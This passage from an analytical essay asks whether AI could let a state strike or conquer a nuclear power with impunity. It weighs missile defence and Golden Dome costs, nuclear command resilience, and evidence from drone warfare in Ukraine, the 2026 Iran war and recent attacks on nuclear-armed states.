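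On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that machine learning could combine data from several sensors to pick out the real warheads. But the software would have to learn largely from rivals' missile tests, which rivals can disguise. A balloon decoy also weighs far less than a warhead, so the two may wobble and cool differently, and a better sensor might detect the difference. That could work against crude decoys, but it would be much harder against decoys designed to wobble and cool like a warhead, particularly since the interceptor's own sensor registers only points of light until the last few seconds.

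### What gets through

If a defence stops 95 per cent of 300 warheads, 15 get through. The American Physical Society group estimates that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the attack, assuming the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each warhead.

| Warheads launched | Get through at 95% | Chance of stopping all at 95% | Get through at 99% | Chance of stopping all at 99% |
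|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | less than one in a million | 3 | 5% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 21% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 74% | 0.06 | 94% |

The rows, from top to bottom, roughly match what Russia, China and North Korea might still have after the first strikes considered in the last section. Missile defence therefore adds little against Russia, even after a very successful first strike, but it could matter a great deal against North Korea.

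No defence has come close to these percentages against long-range missiles. The best recent comparison is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, of which about half failed on their own. Israel and its allies stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest, but they had advance warning, and the missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* likewise argues that the successes of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down small rockets, are no evidence that a national shield against nuclear missiles would work.

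### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting missiles in the boost phase would avoid most of the decoy problem. But Russia and China can launch from deep inside their own territory, where interceptors fired from ships or ground bases can't reach the missiles in time, so the interceptors would have to be based in space.

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it can't stay over one place. The interceptor in the physicists' calculations could reach a slow-burning missile about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface. At any moment, more than 99 in 100 interceptors are therefore too far away to reach a missile launched from a given site, and the owner has to buy more than 100 for each one in range.

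The number also depends on the missile's fuel. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for only about 170. The group estimated how many orbiting interceptors it would take to have at least one in range of each missile:

| North Korean launch | If interceptors fire automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
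| 10 liquid-fuelled missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers apply to missiles launched at nearly the same time from one area. If the launchers were thousands of kilometres apart, different satellites would be in range of each, and the total number of satellites would not have to grow in proportion to the number of missiles.

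The table shows one clear benefit of AI. A country that let software fire interceptors without human approval would need 20,000 fewer of them against ten solid-fuelled missiles. But the interceptors would have to fire 45 seconds after the missiles launched, leaving no time for anyone to check whether a rocket was carrying a warhead or a satellite. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, published in War on the Rocks, Grego and Frederick Lamb, the study's chair, warn that such a defence would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

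The satellites would also be easy to find and attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit that could disable thousands of satellites (*Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). It would damage Russia's own satellites too, but a government about to lose its nuclear deterrent might use it anyway.

### Golden Dome

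The United States is trying to build a defence of this kind. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against every sort of missile attack, including from Russia and China. The goal of the programme, now called Golden Dome, has so far been narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage would defend against a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on America's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he expects to finish that stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems. A second stage, with newer technology such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035.

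Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Without interceptors in space, the CBO's figure drops to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). Winter-Levy has quoted about $3.5 trillion. The estimates differ so much partly because the Pentagon has not published its design and they may not describe the same system.

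The CBO design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit and can engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the estimate at length. Each interceptor satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years before air resistance brought it down, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 of them over two decades. The design also has three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. With four fired at each object, those 180 interceptors could engage 45 objects. The CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

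Nobody has yet tested one of the new space interceptors in flight. Twelve companies are competing for prizes at four milestones. The first involved ground tests, and Guetlein announced in August that all twelve had passed. Defence officials have since dropped five of them from parts of the contest for poor results at that milestone, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters (CNA, *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing on hardware. Firefly was also among the five. Pimpale uses its accounts as evidence that AI could make rockets much cheaper.

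Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein told Defense Daily that the last two milestones are to show that the interceptors work in space and then as part of the wider system. He will decide whether the country can afford them only after that, and he has told lawmakers that he won't put them into production if it can't. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported on November 19 that a Republican-led Senate committee had made deep cuts to the programme's funding for next year.

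### Could AI make interception cheaper than attack?

Pimpale thinks AI could remove the cost barrier, but his example of a $100,000 interceptor against a $1 million missile would require costs to fall by much more than the tenfold drop he forecasts.

A bigger problem is that the example pairs one interceptor with one missile. Pimpale wants to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as in the cancelled American plan Brilliant Pebbles, and most of them would be out of range at any moment. The CBO design needs 780 satellites for every missile it can engage. Even at $100,000 each, those satellites would cost $78 million, 78 times as much as the $1 million missile in his example.

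Real missiles cost more than that. The American Physical Society group uses $20 million for one more intercontinental missile, based on American prices, and estimates that the defence would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to counter it. The CBO's figures give a similar answer:

| Price of one orbiting interceptor | Cost of 780 | Compared with a $20 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | $17 billion | about 860 to 1 |
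| $2.2 million (ten times cheaper) | $1.7 billion | about 86 to 1 |
| $220,000 (a hundred times cheaper) | $170 million | about 9 to 1 |

So the saving that Pimpale forecasts would not come close to reversing the ratio for interceptors in orbit.

The ratio matters less if the attacker is very rich and has already destroyed most of the missiles. CSIS thinks 22 Chinese launchers might survive an American strike. Stopping 22 missiles would take about 17,000 interceptors by the CBO's ratio, or 35,000 by the physicists' ratio for solid-fuelled missiles. At $2.2 million each, the interceptors would cost between $38 billion and $77 billion, less than a tenth of annual US military spending. The United States would have to spend this again every five years, but it could afford to. This is a much better argument for Pimpale's position than his own example, because it depends on what the attacker can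 afford rather than on what each side spends per missile. It also depends on the first strike going about as well as CSIS estimates, and on China not having built more launchers in the meantime.

Pimpale suggests that AI could make interceptors ten times cheaper. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration, which are mostly intellectual labour, take up between half and 70 per cent of spending. He expects larger savings on military products because they involve more paperwork and because every human engineer needs a security clearance, while an AI would need to be cleared only once. He also cites a study that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. That score measures how much of an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much money AI would save.

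Across 30,000 satellites, the design cost per satellite is small, so cheap engineering would save less on each one than it would on a single spy satellite. Ordinary mass production might save more. SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink satellites for about $3 million a tonne. At that price, an interceptor and its housing, together about 0.6 tonnes, would cost around $2 million. The physicists doubt that this comparison is fair, because cheap satellites tend to be less reliable. Another Starlink satellite can cover for one that fails, but a missile gets through if the only interceptor within range fails.

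Some costs would not fall much. AI can't stop air resistance from bringing satellites down or change how long a missile burns, and rockets would still need propellant, metal and test sites. Cheaper launches would save little, since launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the CBO's estimated cost for the space layer.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If AI made interceptors ten times cheaper and the rival's slightly older AI made missiles five times cheaper, the ratio would only halve, from 860 to 430. The rival could also spend the money on decoys, which are already cheap.

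The American Physical Society group thinks a space-based defence would take a decade or more to design and build. SpaceX needed nearly six years to put 7,000 Starlink satellites into orbit, even with the best rockets in the world. If AI cut the whole job to five years, the rival would still see thousands of satellites going up and have years to respond. Pimpale agrees that the rival could add silos, submarines and launchers, but says each would cost the rival more than it would cost the leader to defeat. That may be true of silos, which one or two accurate warheads can destroy, but not of missiles that only orbiting interceptors can stop. His argument therefore holds only if the leader is several years ahead in AI or the rival doesn't respond when it sees the satellites.

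### The nuclear command network

Outsiders can at least use calculations to assess missile defence. Whether AI could stop a government from ordering retaliation is much harder to assess, and is probably the most uncertain part of the impunity claim.

Nuclear command networks are old and varied. One part of the American network used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Old equipment can help an attacker, because it may have flaws that nobody has looked for with modern tools, and repairs can take years. But some of it is harder to hack because it isn't connected to other computers or isn't digital at all. States also build several networks that use different software and radio frequencies, so that one flaw doesn't disable them all. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them.

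If a launch order can travel by five independent routes, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the attacker has only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. If the routes in fact share a component, the chance could be as high as 90 per cent. An outsider can't tell which figure is closer, and the country that owns the network might not know either.

AI has become much better at finding flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. He still thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, and expects AI to be more useful for causing delay or making leaders doubt their sensor data.

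A government could lose its silos during a half-hour delay, but the delay would matter little to a submarine at sea, which can wait for days.

Michael Sulmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, gives three reasons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) why hackers have so rarely achieved anything on this scale: they can't confidently predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules get in their way, and they can't assemble enough experts. He thinks AI agents will greatly expand what cyberattacks can achieve, mainly by removing the shortage of experts.

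For most targets, that might be enough. An attacker that wanted to cause blackouts across a country could try a thousand operations and be satisfied if half of them worked. Against nuclear command, the first obstacle matters most, because the attacker has to know in advance that the order won't get through. More experts, human or artificial, would help it build a better model of the network, but the model can only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The attacker can't test the attack on the real network without risking a war, and staying inside the network to learn more would give the defenders more chances to notice.

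An AI that had stolen the complete designs of a nuclear command network and studied them for months might give its owner much more confidence that an attack would work than any human team could. No public evidence rules this out. But the defender would also be using AI, and nuclear command networks would presumably be among the first systems any government asked it to check.

Governments may also create new weaknesses by adding AI to these networks. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warns that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to do so. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries about automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine over their own judgement. A leader with ten minutes to decide might accept an AI system's high-confidence but mistaken report of an attack. Such a mistake would not help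 an aspiring conqueror, because it could just as easily cause a launch as prevent one.

### Letters of last resort

Destroying or silencing a government doesn't necessarily prevent retaliation, because several states have planned for that situation. Every new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who keep them in safes on board. If a commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain, he opens his letter and follows its instructions, which may or may not be to retaliate. No outsider knows what the letters say, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office, so an attacker can't be sure what the submarines would do.

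The main accident risk is that a submarine commander wrongly decides that Britain has been destroyed. A failure of British transmitters during a crisis might look like destruction to a submarine in the Atlantic, and a British crew can launch without a code from London. But the risk is probably very small, because the commander has plenty of time to check, reportedly in part by finding out whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, and he can't fire without his crew's cooperation.

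The letters fit a nuclear attack much better than a conquest by machines. After a successful drone invasion, the cities would still be standing and Radio 4 might well be on the air under the occupier's control. The commander would have to decide whether a letter about the destruction of his country applied to its capture. A prime minister who feared such an invasion could write a different letter, but a broader instruction would also be easier to misapply.

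### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, in the 1980s, and Russian officers have said that it still exists. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the country's leaders were dead. In other accounts, people make the final decision. In *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman describes officers in a deep bunker who could launch rockets only if three conditions were met: the leadership had switched the system on, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the bunker had lost contact with the general staff. The rockets would broadcast the order to fire as they flew over the country.

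Perimeter could make an accidental war less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will happen without them have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But they might switch it on in a crisis, when false alarms are most likely. A single explosion, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, might then look like a nuclear attack on the leadership if communications also failed. People could stop a mistaken launch only if the system really does leave the final decision to them. Kimball describes growing international agreement that machines must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, but governments have not agreed on definitions or a means of enforcement.

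Like the British letters, Perimeter would be less useful against a conqueror that used no nuclear weapons. Drones and a cyberattack could kill the leaders and cut the cables without setting off the sensors. Russia could make loss of contact a sufficient condition on its own, but then an ordinary communications failure might start a nuclear war.

### Delegated authority

A government can also give commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly did this for several senior American officers in the late 1950s. Pakistan's plans to let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons have a similar effect. Advance permission may be the best protection against an attack on the command network, since commanders no longer need to receive an order. It also works against an invasion by machines, because an officer who sees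 drones landing outside his base can recognise the attack without sensors.

The accident risk grows with the number of people who can launch. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance every year of firing by mistake or without good reason, the chance of at least one such launch over 50 years is about 5 per cent with ten commanders and about 40 per cent with 100. Nobody knows the true figure for one commander, and it would surely be higher in a war. An attacker with very good AI might also try to deceive commanders into standing down, as Amodei suggests, but it would have to deceive all 100, and a failed attempt could provoke a launch.

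### Weapons that don't fly

A country that expected its missiles to fail could deliver nuclear weapons in some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 as one of several answers to American missile defence, and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested one under nuclear power. Interceptors in orbit cannot stop a weapon that stays under water. An attacker would have to destroy the few submarines that carry Poseidon or find the torpedo itself. If the torpedo travelled slowly and quietly, finding it would be at least as hard as finding a submarine.

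Poseidon can hit only targets near a coast, and it is slow for a nuclear weapon. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres. The delay hardly matters for retaliation, but it creates an unusual accident risk. If the war ended or the launch order turned out to be a mistake, Russia might not be able to get a recall signal to the torpedo under water, and it could destroy a port two days after a ceasefire.

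A reactor without a crew can also cause an accident in peacetime. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed five nuclear specialists. American officials concluded that the specialists had been recovering a Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Putin had announced in the same speech as Poseidon.

Winter-Levy adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory before a war. Neither missile defence nor a strike on the state's bases would stop them. But the state could not guard them properly, and they might be stolen or break down. If the enemy found one in peacetime, it would probably assume there were more, and might attack before anyone could set them off.

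## Observation: autonomous weapons in war and against nuclear-armed states

Ukraine has already smuggled small drones deep into Russia, a nuclear power, and flown them into parked strategic bombers. This is one of several recent attacks on nuclear-armed states, whose responses are the best evidence of what such governments do when someone ignores their threats. The wars in Ukraine and Iran also provide the first real data on what millions of drones and AI-assisted planning of air strikes can do to an enemy.

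### Drones and casualties in Ukraine

Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war Russia began with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), Ukraine counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or permanently disabled in September and attributed 32,739 of these casualties, about 70 per cent, to drones. A Ukrainian military spokesman said the same month that the "kill zone", the strip where drones hit almost anything that moves, was 20 kilometres deep. Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Russian bloggers cited in CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* estimated that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for an average of 20 to 35 minutes.

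Ukrainian units have a reason to exaggerate their hits, because they earn points for each confirmed one and exchange the points for more drones and other equipment. They do have to submit a video of each hit. Outsiders cannot verify the casualty totals, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, told the newspaper that drones account for 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also thinks drones have overtaken artillery as the main cause.

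Scharre puts Ukraine's output at four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Ukraine's defence ministry says its procurement agency has ordered 300 per cent more drones in 2026 than in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Kyiv's tally of drone attacks in 2026* (2026, title translated). Even at four million a year, Ukraine builds about eleven drones for every Russian soldier its drones kill or disable. Some of these drones only carry cameras or attack vehicles, and many never reach their targets.

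Ukraine already builds the "millions" of drones that Amodei imagines, and they have not defeated the Russian army. Russia has sustained its army through cash bonuses and increasingly coercive recruitment, without announcing another nationwide mobilisation. Someone who shares Amodei's view can fairly reply that people fly most of these drones, so the number of pilots limits how many can attack at once. An AI might send thousands together.

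### Autonomy, jamming and nets

No reliable public figure exists for the share of drones in Ukraine that are autonomous, but it is clearly small. Scharre writes that most drones are still remotely piloted or use simple automation, such as flying between preset points. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves for the last several hundred metres if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. By the strict definition, these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person has already chosen the target.

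Ukraine's longer-range drones are more autonomous, and some fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary* (Dahm, 2026) said that modern ground robots can move and detect the enemy unaided, but that a person still decides whether to fire. Companies including Shield AI and Swarmer are working on software that would let a group of drones divide up targets among themselves.

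Jamming is the main reason for adding AI to drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. If autonomy cut the failure rate from 70 to 35 per cent, more than twice as many drones would reach their targets without any increase in production. That would be a very large improvement, but far smaller than a century of progress in weapons.

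Both sides also use drones that can avoid jamming without AI. These drones unspool a thin glass fibre behind them and receive the pilot's commands through it, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it has made autonomy less urgent for short flights.

Both armies hang nets over supply roads so that small drones catch their propellers before reaching a truck. Pilots look for gaps, or land a drone beside the road and wait for a vehicle to come out from under the nets. A smarter drone might find the gaps faster, but it couldn't fly through an intact net. There is no good public measurement of how many vehicles the nets save, but the armies keep putting them up, which suggests that they help.

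### Positions taken without infantry

Drones and ground robots can now take prisoners, at least occasionally. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and robots had captured an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war, and that its occupants had surrendered. Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials did not disclose where this happened and that nobody could independently verify the claim.

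A later announcement makes the April claim harder to interpret. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, launched an "Army of Robots". YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) lists among his goals taking a Russian position without infantry within a year, although according to the April claim Ukraine had already done this. He may have meant a position whose defenders fight back.

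Ukraine tried something like that soon afterwards. Russian drones defeated the attack, Axe (2026) reported in November in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe thinks the defeat hardly matters, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later, similar attack could succeed. It could, but Russia can also replace its drones, and a small drone usually costs far less than an armed ground vehicle.

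Most robots at the front have more ordinary jobs. Zelensky said that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, including delivering supplies, evacuating the wounded, clearing mines and attacking directly. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold, mainly because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Holding a trench means shooting at whoever approaches it, which is much simpler than governing a town.

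### How far the front has moved

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American group that maps the fighting, calculated that Russia gained a net 19.89 square kilometres in November 2026. Ukraine's count of Russian casualties that month was 68,104, the highest of the war. That is roughly 3,400 casualties per square kilometre gained, according to Fakty ICTV's *How much territory did Russia occupy in November 2026* (2026, title translated).

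Others think Russia lost ground. *Ukraine's forces retook 88 km² in November* (Kostenko, 2026; title translated) reports a net Russian loss of that size. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), from a newsletter that tracks the front, recorded Russia's sixth weekly net loss in a row at the end of the month. The disagreement may come partly from places that Russian soldiers have entered but don't control. ISW found that Russia had seized or consolidated about 197 square kilometres, or 232 if such places count, and that Ukraine had retaken or cleared 214. On these figures, Russia had a net loss of about 18 square kilometres without those places and a net gain of about 18 with them.

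Whichever count is right, the front is barely moving. *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, an AFP analysis of ISW data published by Arab News, puts Russia's average gain since May at about 10.5 square kilometres a month, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025. Russia holds about 19 per cent of Ukraine. At the rate since May, Russia would need nearly 4,000 years to take the rest.

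Drones have probably favoured defence on land. An attacker has to leave cover and cross the kill zone, while defenders can stay hidden and watch through cameras. Scharre says that drones have made it hard for either side to mass its forces, as armies normally do before a breakthrough. Fakty ICTV reports that in November Russia tried to use the autumn weather to rush vehicles and infantry forward, but gained little.

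Drones are only part of the explanation. Minefields and artillery did much to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023, when both sides had far fewer drones. Attacks can still succeed. Zelensky says that Ukrainian troops have retaken 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements in one area since January, according to Infobae's *Russia made a minimal advance in Ukraine in November and lost ground* (2026, title translated).

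At sea, drones have helped the weaker side more than they have helped defenders in general. Ukraine, which has hardly any large warships, used drone boats and missiles to sink 13 Russian ships and damage dozens more in the war's first two years. By Scharre's figures, a $300,000 drone boat can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine could keep the Russian fleet away from much of its coast this way, but it couldn't use drone boats to land an army in Crimea.

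### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States had a much larger military advantage over Iran than Russia has had over Ukraine. It began bombing Iran alongside Israel at the end of February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Military Times reported, citing The Washington Post. By mid-April the total exceeded 13,000, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

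AI software helped plan the campaign by combining intelligence reports, ranking targets and working out which aircraft and weapons to send against each. Two sources told CBS News that the military was using Anthropic's Claude model, although the Pentagon did not say how (CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). These were planning tools and not autonomous weapons, but they did target analysis that used to take large staffs a long time. Without them, a campaign of this size would have needed many more analysts.

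Faster planning can also mean acting on old mistakes faster. An American missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, and many critics at first blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed human error. Military Times, citing CNN, reported that the coordinates came from intelligence nobody had updated to show the school. If 1 per cent of 13,000 target files were out of date, the bombers would hit 130 wrong places, however well the software ranked the targets.

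The bombing did not give the United States political control of Iran. It killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior figures, but the regime chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him and kept firing missiles and drones. The United States had no army in the country to install a different government. A proponent of the conquest claim could argue that a machine army would have done so, and the war provides no evidence against that. But the war does show that destroying thousands of targets and killing the leadership does not necessarily bring down a government, even one without nuclear weapons.

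Iran also did more damage than its weakness would suggest. Its missiles destroyed a $300 million American E-3 radar aircraft, leaving the United States with 15, and struck five refuelling planes. The United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down about 1,700 Iranian missiles and drones, but the United States used roughly half its Patriot interceptors and 50 to 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles. Scharre gives two estimates for the price of Iran's Shahed drone, $35,000 and $7,000. The table compares both with the prices of three American interceptors.

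| Interceptor | Price | Cost ratio against a $35,000 drone | Cost ratio against a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 to 1 | 571 to 1 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

Scharre concludes from the war that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the military gap between the United States and its enemies. He thinks Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones, that every army will soon have similar tools, and that success will depend on who adopts them best. He is right that Iran could make the war expensive, but it couldn't stop the bombing, so the two sides were still far from equal. The Merops prices also suggest that part of Iran's cost advantage may not last.

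His argument also applies best to technology that spreads easily, as hobbyists' parts and commercial models do. A superintelligence that one government guarded closely might not spread. Scharre himself expects swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate faster than any human pilot could. If only one country had such swarms, they would not make military power more equal.

### Kursk

Russia had made many nuclear threats before Ukrainian troops invaded its Kursk region on 6 August 2024. In September 2022 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff." Russian doctrine at the time allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence.

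Within three weeks of invading Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, Ukraine claimed to hold almost 1,300 square kilometres and 100 settlements. It was the first time since the Second World War that a foreign army had occupied part of Russia proper. Putin's government called its response a counter-terrorist operation, moved more than 100,000 civilians out of the area and later brought in North Korean troops. In April 2025 it announced that it had recaptured the region. In November 2024, while the Ukrainians were still there, Putin approved a broader doctrine that allows nuclear use against a conventional attack posing a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, but he didn't use nuclear weapons.

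A non-nuclear state therefore occupied undisputed Russian territory for months without suffering a nuclear attack. But the occupied area was less than 0.01 per cent of Russia, and Ukraine said it did not want to keep it, so Putin could wait for his army to retake it. Most of the invaders were also soldiers in ordinary vehicles, so Kursk is better evidence about nuclear thresholds than about uncrewed weapons. Drones played their largest part at the end, when fibre-optic models helped the attacking Russians by making the Ukrainians' main supply road extremely dangerous to use.

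### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with drones hidden in cargo trucks. The service said it had used 117 drones and had prepared for about a year and a half. Pilots controlled the drones over Russia's mobile phone network. According to the service, if a drone lost its signal, software could keep it on its planned route.

In 2024, Russia warned that any attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, as Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) recounts. When Ukraine later attacked bases housing bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, Russia launched 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv, all with conventional warheads, and did not renew its nuclear threats.

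The two governments disagree about the losses. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft, destroying at least ten bombers. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten. Russian officials admitted to fires at two bases but said the planes were only damaged and Russia would repair them. Satellite pictures show burnt-out bombers, which contradicts the Russian account. The pictures fit the American figures fairly well, though lighter damage is hard to see from above.

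The raid showed that cheap drones can reach and destroy strategic weapons thousands of kilometres behind the front. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's prediction that small drones could sabotage a nuclear arsenal. A similar raid might work against mobile launchers parked in their garrisons.

It would be much harder to disarm Russia this way. The bombers were parked in the open at bases that anyone could find in satellite images. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every one, Russia would have lost aircraft that carry less than a quarter of its long-range warheads. The rest are for missiles on land and in submarines. A small drone carries a few kilograms of explosive, which would do little damage to a silo's concrete lid, and it can't reach a submerged submarine.

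Russia's restraint is also weak evidence of what it would do if someone attacked its whole arsenal. After losing ten bombers, its leaders could be confident that they could still launch a second strike. If drones had appeared at every submarine port and missile garrison at once, they might have concluded that they had minutes left to use their remaining weapons.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

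Unlike the attacks on Russia, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was between two countries with nuclear weapons. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. A Pakistani minister then boasted that his country had 130 nuclear warheads aimed at India. The defence minister was more careful, saying Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence were directly threatened.

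India attacked anyway, striking nine sites on 7 May that it described as terrorist camps. For the next three days the two countries exchanged air strikes, missiles and hundreds of drones. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons. It also let it be known that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, although the defence minister soon denied that the body had met. A ceasefire began the same day.

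Long-range missiles and drones gave India the option of a quick, limited attack, which it had lacked in 2002. This supports the idea that better machines make limited attacks on nuclear powers more likely, though India neither gained territory nor asked Pakistan to give any up.

Nuclear weapons did not prevent the war, but they may have shortened it. The Kritik Bakis essay argues that fear of escalation draws in outside powers, and notes that the United States helped to arrange the ceasefire. India says it settled the ceasefire directly with Pakistan.

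The essay goes further and argues that nuclear deterrence is generally failing. It adds the case of Israel, whose nuclear arsenal did not stop Iran from firing at the Dimona reactor in March 2026. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons and made no nuclear threat in reply.

These cases are good evidence that nuclear weapons do not stop limited attacks, roughly as theorists of the stability-instability paradox expected. But they are weak evidence about conquest, because none of the attackers tried to overthrow a nuclear-armed government. According to the essay, Putin "evidently came close" to using tactical nuclear weapons in 2022, when Russian troops in Ukraine faced a rout, and his generals and foreign governments seem to have dissuaded him. On that account, he came nearest to nuclear use over a large battlefield defeat outside Russia, and an army of machines advancing on Moscow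 would be a far greater danger to him.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI has also contributed to at least one dangerous moment between nuclear powers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated in the American military during the Iran war. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

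Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises what CNN's sources said. An analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest together with secret intercepts, and it wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding in the standard format, and other officials took it for ordinary intelligence. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation.

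One source said that the report "almost started a war". Sam Biddle (2026) says in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, that the incident could have led to human extinction. Neither judgement has much support. CNN's sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but states have boarded each other's ships before without going to war, and there is no public evidence of what China would have done.

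The incident involved no autonomous weapon, but it is relevant to how leaders might treat an AI's claim to have found an enemy's nuclear forces. Lalwani thought a president might well refuse to believe such a claim, but in this incident military officers nearly acted on a false one because it looked like any other report.

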